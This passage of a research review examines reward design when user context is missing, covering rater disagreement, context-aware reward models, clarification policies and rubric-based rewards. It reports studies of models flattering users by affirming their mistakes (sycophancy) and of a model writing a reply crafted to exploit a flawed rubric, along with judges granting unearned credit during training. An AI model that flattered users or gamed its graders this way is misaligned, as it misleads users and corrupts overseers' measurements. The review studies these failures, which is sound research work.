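| What the raters think | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters decline to choose | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
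| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | Treat the disagreement as noise |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% | Personalise the answer |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | Ask for more information or abstain |

In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a method with both measurements reliably chose the right remedy, while one that saw only anonymous votes did little better than guessing. They did not test real raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) had earlier proved a similar result. A broad class of methods, including most practical ones, can't use anonymous votes to estimate how much people's preferences vary, but can use pairs of votes by the same person.

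Neither measurement shows whether raters disagree because they imagine different situations or because they hold different values. A rater who always imagines a school without a ban will vote consistently, and so will one who cares more about taste than about the rules. A rater who imagines a school with a ban one day and a school without one the next will seem to waver. Treating that disagreement as noise would discard the information the developer needs.

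A more direct test is to add the missing fact to the request and ask the same raters again. If they now agree, they had probably been imagining different situations, and the remedy is to find out which situation applies, for example with a reward model that takes the context as an extra input. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be values, taste or error.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets. Raters often disagreed because the request was underspecified and the two responses answered different, equally valid readings of it. They also disagreed about length, layout, and whether the chatbot should have refused. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) discusses another cause, rater error, which may come from inattention or unclear guidelines. Developers can usually deal with it by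 correcting the mistakes or rewriting the guidelines.

The causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous wording in systematically different ways. Clearer wording would remove that disagreement, but a separate reward model for each group would preserve it as if it were a difference in values.

If the disagreement really is about values, the developer has to give people different answers or decide openly how to weigh their views. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tests the first option. Participants each discussed examples with a language model and reflected on its suggestions about what might be driving their judgements. Another language model then used the conversation to judge new cases on that person's behalf. In two studies with 30 participants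 in total, one on respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard and the other on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, this method was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a similar one without the reflection.

### Adapting to users or agreeing with them

Personalised answers risk *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. A parent asking for a recipe might add "the school bans nuts", which changes the best recipe. The best recipe is still one without nuts if the parent then says "I'm sure peanut butter is fine at a nut-free school".

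A developer can test whether a model is adapting to context or just agreeing with the user by changing one thing at a time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's stated position on questions with known answers, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. The developer can also change a fact the answer depends on, such as a school's rules. If the answer stays the same, the model has failed to adapt. The distinction is less clear for matters of taste, because "my daughter hates oats" is both an opinion and a good reason to choose another recipe.

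People often reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

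Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in raters' votes can become a large one in the model. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its responses, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry model then scores agreement 0.41 higher than correction. Training with the standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to a strength of 0.1, multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, so the model agrees about 94 per cent of the time. If the raters had preferred correction by 60 to 40, the same training would have reduced agreement to less than 1 per cent.

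To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

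They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the bias exactly. They derive this remedy mathematically but don't test it in training. The remedy also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and false beliefs. If the truth of a belief depends on missing context, the developer may not know when to apply the penalty. Penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from accepting correct information about the user's circumstances.

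Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt rates the responses, because a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer responses that agree with it, so they suggest using independent raters. But an independent rater has to guess whether the school bans nuts, which the parent who wrote the prompt knows.

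## Can the missing context be supplied or asked for?

The parent who wants to bake for a class can probably find out whether the school bans nuts. A developer who needs that fact could make up a user and describe them to the graders, have a reward model infer the user's likely situation before judging answers, or train the chatbot to ask.

### Telling the graders who is asking

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context for the 1,881 queries that all three of their models had labelled as needing it. They wrote the context as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described one plausible asker. Three pairs of chatbots then answered the queries, and graders picked the better response in each pair or called a tie.

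The researchers compared three settings. In the first, nobody saw the context. In the second, only the graders saw it, and in the third, the chatbots saw it too. Three people graded every pair of chatbots on each of 100 queries in every setting, making 2,700 ratings. Five language models, known in this role as *model judges*, also graded each pair.

Context raised agreement among the model judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. Among people, the gain was mostly 3 to 5 points. It reached nearly 9 in one comparison, the only one that was statistically significant. Without context, 66 to 71 per cent of people's ratings matched the majority for that query. Three people choosing at random, and calling a tie one time in ten, would match it about 69 per cent of the time. With context, the figure rose to 71 to 76 per cent, so people still disagreed often.

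Context also changed which chatbot won. These are the results for GPT-4o against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

| Who saw the context | People preferred GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Graders only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Graders and chatbots | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

When only the graders saw the context, the model judges' rankings reversed for all three pairs of chatbots, but none of the human graders' rankings did. When the chatbots also saw the context, two of the human rankings reversed. The human reversals therefore seem to come mainly from differences in how well the chatbots adapted their answers. Some of the change could also be chance, because each pair was compared on only 100 queries.

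Graders who knew the context cited style, length or formatting 5 to 7 percentage points less often. This is useful for training because a model can learn to make any answer look tidy.

The researchers also looked at which users a chatbot's answers suit when it knows nothing about who is asking. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of user, and gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. This evidence is fairly weak. When people rated a sample of the same answers, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

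All these chatbots date from 2024, but researchers have since tested whether newer model judges use the context they receive. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether requests were safe. Explaining recent slang that was probably new to the judges raised their average score by about 10 per cent. But when the researchers changed the safety policy, for example by declaring every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe, the judges changed only about 5 per cent of their verdicts on one dataset, when they should have changed more than 15 per cent. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the judges' response to the new policies, so they could evidently interpret the rules.

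A model judge that is told a school bans nuts will probably use that fact, but it may ignore a local standard that conflicts with what it learned in training. If it ignores the standard, the reward will be the same whether or not the developer supplies it.

Sometimes the user has already given the missing context earlier in the conversation, so it doesn't have to be invented. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) removed the earlier part of conversations and asked models to answer the last message alone. A language model judged that the answer changed materially in 44.7 per cent of cases, after weighting. Developers who train or test on isolated messages could avoid losing this context by keeping the whole conversation.

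### Choosing a context, then judging within it

A reward model could make its guess about the context explicit. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split each judgement into two steps. The first estimates how likely each context is, and the second estimates how much better one response is than the other in each context. The overall difference between the responses is the average of these differences, weighted by the probability of each context.

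They prove that the error in this overall lead can't exceed the sum of two parts:

error ≤ Σ P(context) × |error in the lead within that context| + Σ |estimated lead within that context| × |error in P(context)|

Σ means adding up over all the contexts. In the biscuit example, peanut butter leads oat by 0.1 if the school allows nuts and trails by 1 if it bans them. With a 40 per cent chance of a ban, peanut butter's true overall lead is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34. Suppose a reward model estimates the two leads as 0.2 and −0.9 and the chance of a ban as 20 per cent. Its overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.02, which is wrong by 0.32.

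The first part of the bound is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. The error here equals their sum, 0.32, because all the mistakes favour peanut butter. More than two thirds of the error comes from underestimating the chance of a ban, so a developer would gain more by finding out about schools than by collecting more opinions about biscuits.

Separating the choice of context from the judgment of responses within it can move the difficulty without reducing it. If the context were "the best response is the oat biscuits", judging the responses would be trivial, but choosing that context would be as hard as answering the original request. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that less specific contexts, such as a description that settles many different requests, can make the whole problem easier.

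To test the second step on its own, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the better response always depends on the context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An opening about vitamins and the history of the dish suits a student in a nutrition class, while one about sales suits a student entering a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people agreed with its labels on at least 95 per cent of a small sample.

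Without the context, every model was right about half the time, as intended. With a one-sentence criterion, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 86.7 per cent of the time, and further training on the new data raised this to 98.5 per cent. When the context was a description of the asker's situation, the same training raised its accuracy from 74.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The gain was smaller on other researchers' dataset, from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent.

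A model can get these high scores and still tend to ignore the context. The researchers also told models that they wanted bad examples, so worse responses should score higher. One 8-billion-parameter model still gave the higher score to the normally better response 86.5 per cent of the time. The model trained on the new data did so 29.3 per cent of the time.

Choosing the context remains the harder step to test. On 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the trained reward model agreed with users 77.2 per cent of the time without context, and only 78.1 per cent when GPT-4 guessed the context from the request and the two responses. Agreement rose to 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had preferred, but this result is partly circular because the context it wrote can give away the answer.

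A user's past choices can help a model guess the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 infer each one from a few of that user's preferences. Agreement rose from 52.8 per cent with no profile to 63.7 with two examples and 76.2 with 32, close to the 80.3 per cent for the true profile. Real users may be less consistent than profiles that GPT-4 both wrote and applied. Past choices also reveal lasting tastes better than temporary circumstances. A parent's earlier recipes might show a liking for oats, but not that the child has just moved to a school that bans nuts.

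Later work builds on both steps. *MiCRo* (2025) trains several reward models, partly on the same data, and weights them according to the context. To test whether a reward model has used a person's earlier choices, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses those choices, leaves the responses unchanged, and checks whether the model's prediction reverses too. The test includes only cases in which the reversed choices clearly imply the opposite preference. It is stricter than measuring accuracy, because a model can predict many people's preferences correctly from what most people like.

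### When to answer, when to ask and when to cover both

Models have tended not to ask for clarification unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that most of the ten models they tested could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. But when the models had to answer the ambiguous questions, they asked for clarification on at most about 5 per cent of them. This gap is less striking than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The study also tested no model newer than GPT-4.1, from 2025.

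Asking isn't always the best reply anyway. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between answering directly, asking a question, and giving an answer for each likely meaning. The reward is

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions asked) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The developer sets α and β and includes them in the prompt so that one model can adapt to different situations.

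In the earlier phone-call question, 60 per cent of askers mean New York and the rest mean California. Answering "Yes" takes one word and scores 60 for accuracy on average. Asking which state they mean and then giving a one-word answer scores 100, minus the penalty for asking. "Yes in New York, no in California" also scores 100, but uses seven words.

| Situation | α | β | "Yes" | Ask, then answer | Cover both states |
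|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at a desk: words are cheap | 20 | 1 | 59 | 79 | **93** |
| Listening in a car: long answers are tiresome | 10 | 5 | 55 | **85** | 65 |
| Questions and words are both very costly | 50 | 10 | **50** | 40 | 30 |

The researchers trained the model in conversations with a second model that played the user and knew which meaning the user intended. If the assistant covered several meanings, the simulated user picked out the relevant part, and a program scored accuracy by comparing only that part with the reference answer.

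A direct guess might earn the highest reward in a single conversation by luck, because it happens to match what the user meant. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged the rewards for each sequence of actions across all the listed meanings, found the best sequence, and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. They repeated the process three times.

On ambiguous questions about financial documents, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 52.3 when it always answered directly to 65.7 after training, and its reward rose from 42.4 to 54.3. The trained model asked for clarification on 43 per cent of ambiguous questions and 21 per cent of clear ones. On general-knowledge questions the gains were small, and accuracy on the ambiguous ones reached only 19.9, probably because a model of that size didn't know many of the answers, so clarifying the question didn't help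 much.

The trained model also asked for clarification less often when the penalty for asking was higher. On the general-knowledge questions, it asked in 55 per cent of conversations when there was no penalty and 18 per cent when α was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only the written instructions, asked more often as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but it covered several meanings so often that its overall reward was low.

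Two features of the reward could mislead a model. The researchers treated all the listed meanings as equally likely. If there are two meanings and 99 per cent of users intend the same one, asking which one a user means raises accuracy by about 1 percentage point, but the equal weighting makes the gain look like 50. The reward also gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it does.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the stakes into account when deciding whether to ask. Its method estimates how much better the model's best action would be, on average, after hearing the user's answer, and asks only if this gain exceeds a penalty for asking. In the phone-call example, if a correct answer is worth *U*, the model can expect 0.6*U* without asking and *U* after asking, a gain of 0.4*U*. If the penalty were 0.5, the model would not ask when *U* is 1, the paper's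 value for guessing an animal, because the gain would be only 0.4. It would ask when *U* is 10, the paper's value for a correct medical diagnosis, because the gain would be 4. The method needs no extra training and did at least as well as the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 tests, but it relies on the model's own estimates of what users want and how they would reply.

### Real users are harder to question

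Methods for training models to ask for missing context depend heavily on simulated users. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for the timing and usefulness of its questions, but acknowledges that the training needs both labels showing which requests are ambiguous and a simulated user who cooperates and answers accurately.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 language models playing the same roles. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and showed less uncertainty, which made the tasks easier for the assistant. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. *Lost in Simulation*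 (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A model trained with such simulators could learn to ask questions that suit some groups of users better than others.

Questions also take up the user's time, and they don't always help. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a trained model that asked questions and answered correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for a model that never asked. Its questions therefore only lowered its reward, from 0.584 to 0.486.

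A less obvious drawback of asking people questions is that it can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot help 180 people with everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers planted mistakes in two of every three recommendations, and each mistake broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week.

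Participants who had answered the chatbot's questions were more satisfied than the other group, but spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81). They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group, and 76 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 61 per cent. They accepted 60 per cent of the faulty recommendations when the mistake was in the part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere.

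The group that answered questions also got recommendations that better fitted their stated preferences, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the questions alone. It still gives developers a reason not to base the reward for asking on satisfaction or acceptance, because a model could raise its reward by asking friendly questions and then ignoring a requirement.

Some users can't supply the missing information because they don't yet know what they need. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers who used an AI research assistant for two weeks. In 176 of the 203 cases where they rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information missing from the first. Often this was the scope of the question, such as a period or population, but in 37 per cent of the 176 cases it was a technical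 term. Asking users for the right term would be useless if they hadn't learned it yet, and a rough first answer might help them more.

The model may not know what to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if they received the information they requested. When the goal of a task was unclear, the completion rate rose by 15.4 percentage points, but clarification did little to reduce violations of the task's constraints. One plausible reason is that an agent can notice a missing goal more easily than a rule nobody has mentioned.

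### When a question is complete

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define a set of missing facts as sufficient if learning them would leave only one possible answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. Suppose an animal must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is sufficient to identify it. A program can check whether a model asked for enough facts, separately from whether it answered correctly.

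Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems of this kind and found that models often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems that needed two missing facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. The problems covered medicine and logic, but each used a fixed set of rules or possible answers. Nobody has such a set for "Is coffee good for you?", so a developer can't prove that blood pressure, medication and pregnancy are the only facts that matter. Even the phone-call question needs more than the name of one state, since the caller may be in New York and the other person in California.

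When the right answer depends on only a few facts, writing them into the question can make an ordinary answer key work. This takes much more work when many facts matter. With 512 contexts for each of Malaviya and colleagues' 1,881 queries, someone would have to find 963,072 answers to complete the key. A developer can write answers for a sample of these contexts, but the model's behaviour in the others depends on how well it generalises.

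Training only on completed questions would also give the model no practice at noticing missing context. The developer can instead give the extra facts to a simulated user, hide them from the model, and grade the final answer against the complete question. The model then has to decide whether to ask, as it would with a real user.

Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and graded the answers against the original, complete versions. Even with GPT-5.4, the answers met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reward based only on citations would not have detected this decline.

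Some tasks have no single right answer to store, even with complete context. If the student writing about pineapple on pizza specifies the class, the length and the audience, a grader will have good reason to prefer the essay about nutrition to the one about sales. But many essays about nutrition would serve the student equally well, and comparing each one with a stored essay would mostly measure how similar their wording was.

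## Can a list of criteria applied by a model judge replace the answer key?

A teacher grading thirty essays about pineapple on pizza can check whether each one makes a clear claim and uses evidence, for example about nutrition, then add up the marks, without comparing it to a stored essay. A developer can do the same with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt, that a model judge applies to each response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to education and say that graders should be able to check each criterion separately and get the same result each time.

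### From criteria to a reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My acne isn't clearing up. Should I try isotretinoin?" Isotretinoin is an effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The rubric's author lists what a good reply should contain, with positive weights, and what it should avoid, with negative ones. The judge reads the prompt, the reply and the criteria, and gives a yes or no for each criterion. A program then calculates the reward, ignoring the minus signs:

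reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total of all weights

Reply A says that the drug is for stubborn acne and that patients need regular check-ups. Reply B leaves out the check-ups but adds, "Don't take it if you might be pregnant."

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that doctors usually keep the drug for severe or stubborn acne | +4 | Met | Met |
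| If the patient may be pregnant, advises against the drug | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions regular check-ups during treatment | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the drug has no serious side effects | −5 | Avoided | Avoided |
| **Reward** | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The pregnancy criterion is conditional, so the judge needs a rule for askers to whom it doesn't apply. If the prompt had said that the asker was a man, the rewards would depend on that rule:

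| Rule when the condition is false | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Met only if the reply gives the warning | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Met automatically | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Left out of the calculation | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Requiring the warning even when the user is a man rewards useless advice. Counting the criterion as met follows the material conditional of textbook logic, and leaving it out works like de Finetti's called-off bet. GRPO would make the same update under either of the last two rules, because adding the same 8 points to every attempt doesn't change how the attempts compare. In an evaluation, though, the unearned points make a poor reply look better than it is.

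The original prompt is harder because it doesn't say whether the asker might be pregnant. One judge may treat pregnancy as possible and another may treat the criterion as not applicable, so the reward depends on the judge's assumption about the asker, as it did with human raters. The rubric writer can avoid this by writing "Says that nobody who might be pregnant should take the drug". A reply then earns the points by stating the conditional claim, whoever is asking. A rubric could likewise give full marks to "Right in France, left in Britain", which earned nothing from an exact-match answer key, or reward the model for asking which country the driver is in.

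### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context, among other things. In one group of conversations, which tests context-seeking, the user has left out something important and a reply can earn points by asking for it, but only if a physician noticed in advance what was missing.

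Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert criteria are worth paying for. Their advice on writing criteria is still useful. They have each writer read several responses and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A writer who looked only at the request might reward a list of beginners' vocabulary.

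The authors also test each criterion on the judge. They grade a response by hand and check that the judge agrees, then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration. The judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration more exactly.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Partial credit probably helped. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 15, so GRPO can learn from a group of attempts even when none meets every criterion. Even the best model on the public leaderboard in June 2026 met every criterion on only 40.4 per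 cent of these tasks.

Expert criteria are expensive, so many developers have language models write them instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical and science prompts and used the rubric scores as rewards in GRPO. Its main baseline was a judge that gave each response one overall Likert rating, without a list of criteria. A later version of the paper reports relative gains over this baseline of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics also helped smaller judges agree better with human preferences.

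The earlier figure of 28 per cent is a relative gain. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* reports scores of 0.249 for the baseline and 0.319 for the rubric method, out of a possible 1, so the absolute gain was about 7 points on a scale of 100. The best method in that version of the paper showed the judge the whole rubric and let it choose one overall score, rather than using a weighted average, so some of the gain may come from how the judge itself weighed the criteria.

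HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics might score higher there partly by learning what earns points from such graders. GPQA-Diamond uses an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that rubric training improved the answers themselves.

### General principles instead of criteria for each prompt

If each prompt has its own rubric, someone has to write it or trust a model to do so. The alternative is to use one short set of principles for every prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model chose which of two responses better followed a written principle, such as being less harmful, and its choices replaced human votes in training a reward model. The principles were short enough for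 anyone to read and criticise. But "choose the less harmful response" doesn't mention isotretinoin, so when a question is about that drug, the judge has to supply the medical knowledge and guess who might be asking.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two. They start from general written principles and have the judge turn these into specific criteria for each pair of responses. The judge lists the important differences between the responses, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to +2. A program then takes the weighted average of the scores.

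In the earlier biscuit example, the judge might compare a plain peanut butter recipe with a longer reply that covers both schools that ban nuts and schools that allow them. It might give a weight of 3 to whether the reply works if the school bans nuts, and a weight of 1 to how quickly the reply gets to the recipe. If the longer reply scores +2 on the first criterion and −1 on the second, its overall lead is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25. Nobody had to foresee the question about nuts, because the judge draws its criteria from differences between the two replies. But if neither reply mentions nuts, the judge may not include a criterion about them.

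Jia and colleagues report better results than strong open reward models on four standard tests, without training the judge. But they do tune the general principles, using a model to propose edits and keeping those that best reproduce about 2,000 human preferences. If the raters imagined different situations, the principles will tend to fit the situation most of them imagined, as a reward model would. The advantage over a reward model is that a developer can read the principles and object to them.

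OpenAI researchers have used rubrics to find out what a reward model has learned. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method in which one model writes candidate rubrics and a judge uses each to compare pairs of responses. The rubrics that best reproduce the reward model's preferences earn the highest reward, so the first model learns to write rubrics that match those preferences.

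ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of people who knew OpenAI's policies well. The ordinary users' rubric rewarded concrete output even if it contained "minor inaccuracies", and rewarded accepting the user's premise. It also suggested that the reward model might penalise a refusal to guess. The experts' rubric ranked a targeted question above a partial answer based on guesswork. A developer who wants a model to ask about missing context would therefore do better with the experts' preferences, and could see why from the rubrics before training on either set.

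For ordinary users, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on only about 76 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but some probably reflects judgement that doesn't fit into a page of text. ARGO also learns only one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when a domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. They suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt. They haven't yet tested whether deleting an unwanted preference from the rubric and training on the edited version would remove that preference from the chatbot.

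### Questions that are too vague, and questions without an answer

A rubric can only be as specific as the question allows. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that good answers to "explain machine learning" vary too much for any list to cover. The rubric's writer can use vaguer criteria, but these leave most of the decisions to the judge. For example, "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" states the fact the judge should look for, while "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, other judges' agreement with a reference judge averaged 0.72 on specific criteria and 0.61 on vaguer ones, although there were only 59 vaguer criteria.

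One option is to have a language model narrow the question before writing the rubric, but Zhang and colleagues found that this often went wrong. In one case, a user asked what testosterone level is safe in men, and the model changed this to a question about the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. The new criteria required a particular number and explicit mention of the guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so they gave GRPO no training signal. The society did publish a testosterone guideline that year, but other rewritten questions cited documents that didn't exist, so their rubrics tested whether the model being trained refused to answer.

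One remedy is to write the question and the rubric together. Researchers take one or two key points from strong models' answers and build a scenario in which those points are the right answer. For example, a question about testosterone became one about a sports doctor whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, had an unusually high reading. Ten of the 13 criteria in its rubric distinguished among the four responses. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, training on such questions raised a model's score from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics on the original questions instead lowered the score from 71.0 to 68.6.

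The improvement on ArenaHard suggests that the skill carries over to questions nobody has rewritten. But the method invents the context that the user left out, so the model gets no practice at noticing when context is missing. Other training on completed questions has the same limitation.

Some questions are specific but have no answer that the available evidence supports. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 such tasks, each with a few documents and a question that asks for a firmer conclusion than they support. One asks for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage to one decimal place and without hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so an honest reply has to explain that they don't give a probability.

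Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rubric for this task that gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. Another model then read the rubric and wrote a reply to exploit it. That reply scored 100 out of 100, compared with 36 for the honest reply.

Qin and colleagues repeated this on 150 tasks with rubrics written by eleven models. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest reply scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8 per cent of tasks with the best rubric writer, Claude Opus 5, and 26 per cent with the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. Telling the rubric writers to guard against unsupported claims did not eliminate this difference.

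These percentages are uncertain because they depend on the set-up of the model that decides whether a reply is dishonest. When the researchers changed only that set-up on 45 especially hard tasks, keeping the same rubrics, replies and scores, the rate of exploitation was 33.3, 75.6 or 66.7 per cent. The attacker had also read the rubric. A model in training normally can't do that, though it might find the same trick over millions of attempts. The failure clearly exists, but nobody knows how often it would occur in training.

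On the same 45 tasks, attackers never beat rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence did and did not support. So an author can write a safe rubric for an impossible question, but only if they already know it is impossible. Similarly, when a question leaves out context, the author has to notice what is missing. Unless they see that the answer to the acne question depends on pregnancy and write a criterion for it, the rubric will reward a confident "yes".

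### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effects of training a model against a rubric for a long time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using one of two judges. The cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of both.

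At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the model had newly met according to its training judge, and measured the share that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so most of the apparent new progress late in training wasn't real. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't grow.

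Both judges made similar mistakes. In about 36 per cent of these, a criterion required several things and the judge accepted a response that provided only some. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted something on roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion required a reply to warn against isotretinoin in pregnancy and explain why, a judge might accept a warning without a reason, treat "talk to your doctor first" as a warning, or give credit for any mention of women's health.

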